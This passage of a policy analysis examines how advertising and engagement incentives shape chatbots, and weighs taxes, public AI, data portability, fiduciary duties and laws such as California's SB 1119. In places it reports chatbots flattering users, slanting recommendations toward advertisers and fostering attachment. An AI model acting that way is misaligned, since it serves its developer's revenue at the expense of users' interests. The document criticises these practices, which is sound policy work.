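The tax proposal has the clearest mechanism. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the American system taxed labour at about 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a worker who costs $50,000 before tax costs the employer $62,500, while software priced at $55,000 before tax costs $57,750. The employer buys the software, even though the worker would be cheaper without the taxes. But a higher tax on software would apply equally to a tool that replaces aircraft mechanics and one that helps them diagnose faults, so it would reduce automation more reliably than it would encourage pro-worker tools.

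Acemoglu and colleagues are probably too optimistic about grants. The US federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they call "surely enough money to move the needle", but that is about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. They are more cautious about prizes, because most competitors would fail and so many publicly funded failures may be politically unacceptable in the US.

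Looser licensing would help some workers at others' expense, for example by letting nurse practitioners with a good diagnostic tool do work that only doctors can legally do now.

### Publicly owned AI

Governments could also build AI themselves. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that many harms blamed on AI come from business strategies rather than the technology, and they want public models that people can use at cost, like a utility. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* describes the public option as a counterbalance to private companies that would also set an implicit standard for them. If a public assistant gave neutral shopping advice, for example, users could compare it with advice from an assistant that earns commissions.

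One working example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Anyone can inspect its training data and code. Sanders and Schneier put its computing cost at between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. At its November run rate, OpenAI takes in $100 million in about 18 hours.

The Apertus team also chose what to reward. It used another AI model to score replies to controversial questions against a charter of Swiss civic principles, such as privacy and personal autonomy. The public had little part in writing the charter, though the team surveyed about 140 residents, who mostly agreed with it.

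About 40% of the training data for Apertus, a Swiss AI model, is in languages other than English. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the canton of Ticino has chosen the model to translate administrative documents. This use suits a migration office that handles private papers in many languages. By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus four million times, though its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

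Apertus is limited mainly by its quality. An engineer at a company that likes and uses it estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions, found the July 2026 version better but still hadn't used it for clients, partly because its answers weren't faithful enough to their sources. One of the project's leaders told the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". That is sensible given its budget, but a model that few people would choose over ChatGPT can't put much pressure on OpenAI.

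Public bodies may get more for their money by adapting an open model than by training one. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained its early models from scratch, then switched to adapting open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, and has since adapted Apertus. Adapting a model is cheaper, but a public body that adapts a company's model depends on the choices the company made in training it.

Public AI also needs funding. The nonprofit service that offers Apertus for free relies on donated computing, and it has said it will explore subscriptions and advertising. The Swiss team has helped found a cooperative to look after the model long term. The team's scientists want to keep politicians out of their decisions, which protects Apertus from a government that wants flattering answers but also gives voters little control over a model they pay for.

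### Taking your data with you

Companies have less power over customers who can take their chatbot's memory with them when they leave. If a transfer tool cut the switching cost in the earlier example from $60 to $12, the provider could add only $1 a month to its price, instead of $5, before switching would save a customer money over a year.

American mobile phone customers gained the right to keep their numbers when switching carriers in 2003. Minjung Park found that prices then fell by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes and by nearly 7% for those with the most. Heavy chatbot users might also benefit most from being able to switch easily, since they have the most history to move. Some AI companies already make switching easier without being legally required to. In October 2025, Anthropic let Claude's subscribers import memories from other chatbots and export their own. A company trying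 to catch up with ChatGPT has more to gain from easier switching than OpenAI does.

Transferring a file of memories won't move a business's automated workflows, and it could do harm if someone moved years of confidences from a careful company to one that used them to sell things.

Easier switching may also make companies compete harder for people's time. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that offer free services, earn more the longer people use them, and choose how addictive to make them. A more addictive service is less worth joining but harder to stop using. In one version, a person who spends *a* hours on a service with addictiveness *d* gets only *a* − *d* hours' worth of benefit.

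Someone with four hours to divide between two services gets the most from their time by having the same number of useful hours on each, because each extra hour on a service adds less benefit than the last.

| | Hours on A | Hours on B | Useful hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is addictive | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only A is (*d* = 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both are (*d* = 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a user divides four hours between services run by companies A and B. A can take half an hour from B by making its service more addictive, and B has the same reason to respond. Once both have done so, each has as much of the user's time as before, but the user gets half the benefit. A monopolist would already have all four hours, so it would gain nothing by making its service addictive.

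The result can reverse when people have time to spare. A monopolist will then make its service more addictive to gain more of their time, until they are barely willing to join. Competition gives users an alternative, so companies have to offer something better. Ichihashi and Kim also find that companies which charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention don't make their services addictive. But users can still be better off with the free services, because companies that charge may keep more of the benefit.

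This suggests that portability would help most with assistants that people use to get things done for a flat fee. Portability is riskier for companion apps that compete for teenagers' time and earn money from every message. The same caution applies to antitrust enforcement, which Acemoglu and colleagues hope will allow better business models to emerge.

### Taxing digital advertising

A tax on digital advertising could make attention less profitable. In 2019 Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed that governments tax revenue from targeted digital advertising, at rates that rise with a company's size. He hoped the tax would push companies towards subscriptions, and the rising rates would also reward large companies for splitting up. In 2024 Acemoglu and Johnson proposed a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. With annualised advertising revenue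 of $2 billion, OpenAI would owe $750 million a year.

How much the tax would change a chatbot depends on how profitable each ad is. In the earlier example, a company weighing an ad against the chance of a future subscription gained by showing any ad that earned more than about 5.9 cents. A 10% tax would raise this threshold to 6.6 cents, and a 50% tax to 11.9 cents. The mortgage ad, which earned 20 cents, would still appear under either tax.

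A tax on revenue also applies equally to a labelled ad and a hidden sales pitch. Unless the law covered sales commissions, companies could switch to those, which might be worse for users. Some people could also lose their free service, as they could under a strict limit on ads.

Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021. Conduit Street's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down “Pass-Through” Ban in Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax* (2025) gives its rates as 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue, and reports that officials expected it to raise up to $250 million a year for schools. The law also barred companies from showing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in 2025 because it restricted free speech.

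In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck down the state's tax on digital advertising revenue. Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026) explains that the tax broke a federal law that bars discrimination against internet commerce, and that its rates unconstitutionally depended on global revenue rather than activity in Maryland. Avalara (2026), a tax software company, reported that the state had collected about $535.5 million by July and left it unspent because of the lawsuits. The company expected the state to appeal. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Maryland Digital Advertising Tax Struck Down* warns that the rulings may also threaten a 10% tax in Illinois and a tax on targeted advertising in Utah, both due to start in 2027.

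These defeats mostly concern how a state may tax. Congress could avoid the conflict with the internet law by passing a national tax. The defeats are also weak evidence about whether such a tax improves products, since a rate of at most 10% in one small state was unlikely to make Google redesign anything. Austria has taxed online advertising at 5% since 2020, and Google responded by adding a 5% charge to advertisers' bills there.

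### Can a company's structure protect it from its investors?

The people who control a company can also decide to forgo revenue, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have legal structures that are supposed to make this easier. Each is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who fail to do so. A user who was persuaded by a chatbot to make a bad purchase couldn't sue on these grounds.

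Anthropic also has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the trust generally elects a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Investors who bought shares when trading began on 19 November therefore gained little power to demand that Claude carry ads. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also puts the company's computing commitments, which make revenue harder to turn down, at about $800 billion.

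OpenAI answers to a nonprofit foundation that owns 26% of the business and can appoint or remove every company director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) notes that a special share would let the foundation keep this power even if it sold its stake. A foundation committee can also halt the release of a model. But mostly the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this oversight. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique by campaigners, only two of the foundation's 11 directors have no seat on the company's board.

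The clearest test of OpenAI's structure came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a later review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety. The board had the legal power to act but couldn't use it against people the company needed.

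*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different structures, all three resolve any tension in favour of their financial interests. That is a little too strong. In early 2026 Anthropic risked its business with the American military by refusing to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It has also turned down advertising, though this has cost it little so far.

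Anthropic's managers made both of those decisions, and there is no public evidence that the trust required either. There is also no public case of OpenAI's committee stopping a release. So far, the restraint seems to depend more on who runs the company than on its legal form, and the founders won't run Anthropic for ever. The trust and the foundation could provide better evidence by publishing an annual list of the commercial decisions they asked managers to change and how much revenue each change cost.

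## What can law require or forbid?

A company's managers can quickly drop a voluntary promise, but they cannot drop a statute. Existing laws on contracts, privacy, competition and tax also affect which revenue models are profitable. In *Attention Capitalism*, Newman (2026) argues that American law has for decades favoured businesses that collect people's attention and sell it to advertisers. If so, a government that leaves chatbots to the market keeps rules that already favour advertising.

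### How existing law favours attention

American courts generally enforce a contract only if each side gives something of value. In *Lewis v. YouTube*, a California court enforced YouTube's terms against a user, including a clause that limited the company's liability. It reasoned that such clauses are appropriate when a company offers the public a free service. Newman points out that this is inconsistent. There was a contract to enforce only if users gave YouTube something of value in return, such as their videos and attention, and in that case YouTube had no claim to the leniency that a charity might deserve. A court that followed the same reasoning could give people on ChatGPT's ad-funded free plan less protection than subscribers, although OpenAI earns money from both.

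Competition law has similarly overlooked people who use free services. In 2007 a federal court dismissed a claim that Google was monopolising search, partly because the plaintiff had cited no authority for applying antitrust law to free services. A decade earlier, Congress had lifted a limit of 40 radio stations per owner, and one company went on to acquire more than 1,200. Officials reviewing the mergers considered harm to advertisers but not to listeners, who ended up hearing more advertisements.

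A 2001 privacy ruling found that the attention people lose to targeted advertisements isn't a loss under the federal computer fraud statute. Judges have regularly cited it when dismissing later claims.

Newman's tax argument is weaker. Companies can deduct the full cost of advertising in the year they buy it, even if a campaign builds a brand that lasts for decades. Newman contrasts this with research costs, which companies had to deduct over several years. But that requirement began only in 2022, and a 2025 law let companies deduct domestic research immediately again. The tax advantage is also too small to explain why so many internet companies sell advertisements. If a company spends $100 million on advertising and pays tax at 21%, deducting everything now saves $21 million, while spreading the deduction over five years would be worth about $17.5 million at a 10% discount rate. The difference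 is a subsidy of 3.5 cents per dollar spent on advertising.

Newman, who oversaw the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust cases against Amazon and Meta, shows convincingly that the law isn't neutral, but doesn't measure how much difference the law has made. Google and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising in Europe, where privacy law is stricter.

Apart from taxes on advertising, Newman's main new tool is a hard limit on how much advertising can be shown. Britain allows some television channels seven minutes of advertising an hour, and a similar rule for screens would limit advertisements to 11.67% of the space. Ji and colleagues found that whether a limit helps users depends on how strict it is. A limit would also not prevent a chatbot from slanting a recommendation within its answer, because that takes up no advertising space. Newman accepts that American courts might strike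 down such limits as restrictions on free speech.

### A duty to act for the user

Lawyers and trustees have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act in someone else's interest. A lawyer can charge high fees but can't secretly take money from the other side. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed a proposal to treat companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries" with similar duties to their users.

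Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the idea of fiduciary duty to AI assistants that people use for months. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, and users come to rely on it without being able to check whose interests it serves. Employers have similar power over employees without being their fiduciaries, so Lange also requires an undertaking to act for the other person, which a developer can give through design. An assistant that expresses concern and invites people to confide in it encourages them to rely on it, whatever the terms of service say.

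This step is open to doubt, since a shop assistant doesn't become a trustee just by being friendly. The step is most convincing for companion apps and for chatbots that give medical or financial advice. Lange also applies it to general assistants that people have used for months and told personal details.

Four duties would follow:

- Loyalty: the developer doesn't put its own interests, or an advertiser's, above the user's.
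- Care: it finds out about harms that build up too slowly for users to notice.
- Candour: it tells users about important changes, and its product doesn't promise a lasting relationship that the company won't maintain.
- Good faith: it revises the assistant only for purposes that users could reasonably expect when they signed up.

The duty of loyalty explains why fixing a model's behaviour isn't enough. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, the worst of the flattery stopped. But return visits remained valuable to the company, which still decided what the next version would be like. Lange compares this kind of conflict to that of a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from. The trustee has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because the client was entitled to a decision made without that temptation.

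The severity of a developer's conflict of interest depends on what it measures. Feedback on whether advice worked creates no conflict. Thumbs-up ratings are an imperfect guide to users' interests, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings reward flattery and does nothing because correcting this would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or sales create a conflict from the start, because the company's income depends on them. An ad-free company that chose its models by renewal rates would have the same conflict as one that sells ads.

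Fiduciary law has a strict rule for such conflicts. The fiduciary must eliminate the conflict or, if that is impossible, neutralise it so that it doesn't affect decisions. If neither is possible, the conflicted activity must stop. To neutralise the conflict, Lange would have developers:

- separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training and tests;
- submit training and tests to independent review, and justify in writing any choice that favours engagement over users;
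- keep a record of the basis for each decision that affects users;
- make identifiable people responsible for those decisions.

Lange doubts that these measures can fully work yet, because developers struggle to separate engagement from what they train models to do. If the measures fall short, the rule would require developers to stop. On the most natural reading, a company could comply by no longer using retention in its training and release decisions, and could keep its chatbot running.

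A duty of good faith could also stop a developer from making its assistant less agreeable. Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant challenge people more, expects to lose engagement, and announces the change in advance. On Lange's account, the developer still breaches its duty if it imposes its own idea of what is good for users on people who signed up for something else. That seems right for a writer who deliberately set up a gentle critic, but too strict for users who never asked for flattery. Lange suggests offering the change as a setting where possible, similar to Anderson and colleagues' well-being mode.

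Lange's proposals concern how companies should organise themselves. A legislature that wanted to enforce them would still have to decide who could sue and what the penalties would be.

### Can directors serve users and shareholders?

The best-known objection comes from Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. If a company would lose $50 million a year by removing return visits from its release criteria, a duty to users might require the change even though the duty to shareholders seems to forbid it. Khan and Pozen expect directors to put shareholders first and interpret the duty to users so narrowly that it costs the company little.

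In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) replies that Delaware law doesn't let directors choose profit over legality. Directors who knowingly let a company violate its legal obligations can be liable even if the violation made money. Once a statute created the duty to users, complying with it would be part of the directors' job. Tuch adds that financial companies already owe fiduciary duties to clients, and that courts haven't found these incompatible with duties to shareholders.

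Tuch's position is stronger, at least where a statute spells out what the company must do. The objection is even weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must already balance shareholders' interests against other interests.

Khan and Pozen's other worry is harder to answer. They fear that the fiduciary label would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of online platforms and distract lawmakers from stronger rules. Balkin's version would let companies keep selling targeted advertising as long as they didn't betray users' trust. A duty that mild might change little. One strict enough to end the conflict would in effect ban some revenue models, which a legislature could do directly. Tuch accepts that the effect on business models depends on the content of the duty, which its supporters need to specify.

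A fiduciary duty would still be useful against tactics nobody has thought of yet. For example, a duty of loyalty could cover a chatbot that hints it has more to say, which a ban on autoplay doesn't.

### What California and New York require

Lawmakers have so far preferred specific rules, most of which protect children.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main revenue incentive affected |
|---|---|---|
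| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Very long sessions, slightly |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Very long sessions, slightly |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 | Children's time, return visits and attachment; targeted advertising |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Bill in the US Senate | Advertising to minors |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Applied since February 2025 | Any that leads to seriously harmful manipulation |
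| EU Digital Fairness Act | In preparation | Addictive design and hard-to-cancel subscriptions |

New York requires companion apps to remind all users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, that they aren't talking to a human. The apps must also direct users who express suicidal thoughts to sources of help. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which could hurt a small company, but OpenAI takes in about that much every ten seconds.

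The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is similar, but requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors, and adds a suggestion to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law does not address advertising or training models for engagement.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that year after technology groups lobbied aggressively. The bill would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of required safeguards. Newsom objected that it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

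In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. As Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain, companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), affects several ways of earning money from children:

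- Time: by default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day.
- Return visits: push notifications are off by default, and companies must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks or telling children to come back often.
- Attachment: companies must take similar steps against simulated romance, excessive flattery, and requests for purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going.
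- Switching costs: the chatbot's memory of past conversations is off by default, so a child has less to lose by leaving.
- Advertising: companies can't use personal information from a child's conversations to target advertisements, or sell that information.

Only a parent can change the default settings. The daily limit applies separately to each company, so a teenager could still spend six hours a day across three companies' apps. The rule on purchases may not cover all of the pressure to pay. The woman who used up her free messages arguing with her AI boyfriend was led to pay by the app's message limit, without any request from the companion. She was an adult, but it isn't clear that the rule would apply even to a child in the same situation.

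The advertising rules have a larger gap. An earlier version of the law, *SB 1119*, would have required companies to prevent product advertising during a conversation, according to a legislative analysis. The final law lets companies show a child labelled advertisements based on goods or services the child expresses interest in during that session. This is close to what ChatGPT's advertisers pay for. The labels may not protect children much, since labelling barely reduced persuasion among adults in the e-book experiment.

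OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The advertising rules have little effect on the company, because it had already said it wouldn't show advertisements to users it believed were under 18. They matter more for companion apps with young users and for any company that might go back on such a commitment.

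SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. The section that deletes them has no delayed start date, so the reminder may lapse in January 2027, six months before the new time limits begin.

Nobody appears to have measured whether either state's reminders have changed how people use chatbots. Evidence from gambling and gaming isn't encouraging. Pop-up messages stopped very few gamblers. After China strictly limited children's online gaming in 2019, David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no sign that heavy gaming had fallen. Their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a fall among children.

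### Washington and Brussels

Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbots from advertising to minors nationwide. The ban would include advertisements based on the current conversation, which California does not prohibit. It wouldn't affect subscriptions or the sale of extra messages. The Act is still a bill, so it has had no effect yet.

The Federal Trade Commission can act under existing law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they earn money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The orders are part of a study, which collects information but doesn't require companies to change their products.

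In 2026 the FTC also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An investigation of those subjects might never examine what the companies reward in training. It has produced no ruling that would show other companies what to avoid.

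The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. OpenAI projects sales of $35 billion for 2026, so the maximum fine on those sales would be $2.45 billion.

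The ban covers adults and doesn't depend on how a company earns its money. But the harm must be significant, and ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulation in itself. A chatbot that steered readers towards sponsored novels might distort their decisions without harming any of them enough to break the ban. One that steered people in debt towards expensive loans would be much more likely to fall under it. There is no public sign yet that the ban has changed how any company trains its chatbot.

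The planned Digital Fairness Act could cover less serious harm. The European Commission's 2025 consultation asked about addictive design, manipulative interfaces, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A ban on difficult cancellation would directly make it easier to switch services. The Act's effect on chatbots will depend on whether "addictive design" includes the way a model talks as well as buttons and notifications.

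Rules against particular features can also be too broad. On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed another law that requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or exclude those users. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the definition is so broad that the law would effectively ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from essential information.

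### Proving that a model was tuned for revenue

Suppose a company tests two versions of its chatbot. Within a month, 60% of users return to version A and 62% return to version B, but version B solves 3% fewer problems. The company releases version B. A regulator would have to prove different things under different laws.

| Legal basis | What the regulator must show | Would version B be enough? |
|---|---|---|
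| EU ban on manipulation | Manipulative techniques, distorted decisions and likely significant harm | Probably not |
| American law on unfair practices | Substantial harm that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Probably not |
| American law on deception | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Only if the company had promised otherwise |
| Fiduciary duty of loyalty, if enacted | That the company put its interest in return visits ahead of users' interests | Probably, even without proof of harm |

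The law on deception gives regulators a way to hold companies to their public promises. If OpenAI's managers chose between versions of ChatGPT by how many ad clicks each produced, the FTC could argue that the company had misled users by promising to keep answers independent of advertising. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue, so the law unfortunately gives companies a reason not to make such promises.

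Outsiders can gather some of the evidence. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain brand in 20% of relevant conversations, and in 22% when the brand is advertising. A tester would need about 6,500 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software could collect them cheaply, but the result wouldn't show why the difference existed.

To show why, a regulator would need the company's records:

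- the signals that made up the training reward, and how much each one counted;
- test results for every version the company considered, including those it rejected;
- the written reasons for each release, and the targets on which managers' bonuses depended;
- working copies of the old models, so that investigators could repeat the tests.

One release proves little, because version B might have been faster or safer in ways that made up for the unsolved problems. A pattern across many decisions is more convincing. Suppose that in 12 of a company's last 40 decisions, the version that brought back more users also helped them less. If the company chose that version in 11 of the 12, return visits probably decided its choices, but if it did so in only three, they probably didn't.

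Internal messages can show a company's motive, but that isn't always enough to win a case. In its antitrust case against Facebook, now Meta, the FTC quoted Mark Zuckerberg writing that buying Instagram and similar companies would give Facebook a year or more before anyone could catch up. The FTC lost in November 2025 because the judge found that it hadn't proved Meta was still a monopoly.

California's new law will produce some of the necessary records. Companies must document how they assess risks to children, and independent auditors must certify their findings under penalty of perjury. But companies don't have to state in the required risk assessment what they rewarded in training. The attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause, and must then keep it confidential.

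A company could also avoid creating evidence by never measuring whether its chatbot helps people. It would then have no record if a version raised return visits but solved fewer problems. Lange's duty of care is meant to prevent this, because a fiduciary who could find out about harm breaches that duty by choosing not to. If a company claimed that monitoring was too expensive, outside reviewers would check its costs and could publish their findings. The company would have to watch its users more closely, though Lange accepts that a sincere concern for privacy can justify monitoring them less.

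Legislators could require that, before each major release, a senior manager sign a statement listing every metric the company used to train the model and choose between versions. A regulator would then have to prove only that the list was false, which is much easier than proving what the company was trying to achieve.
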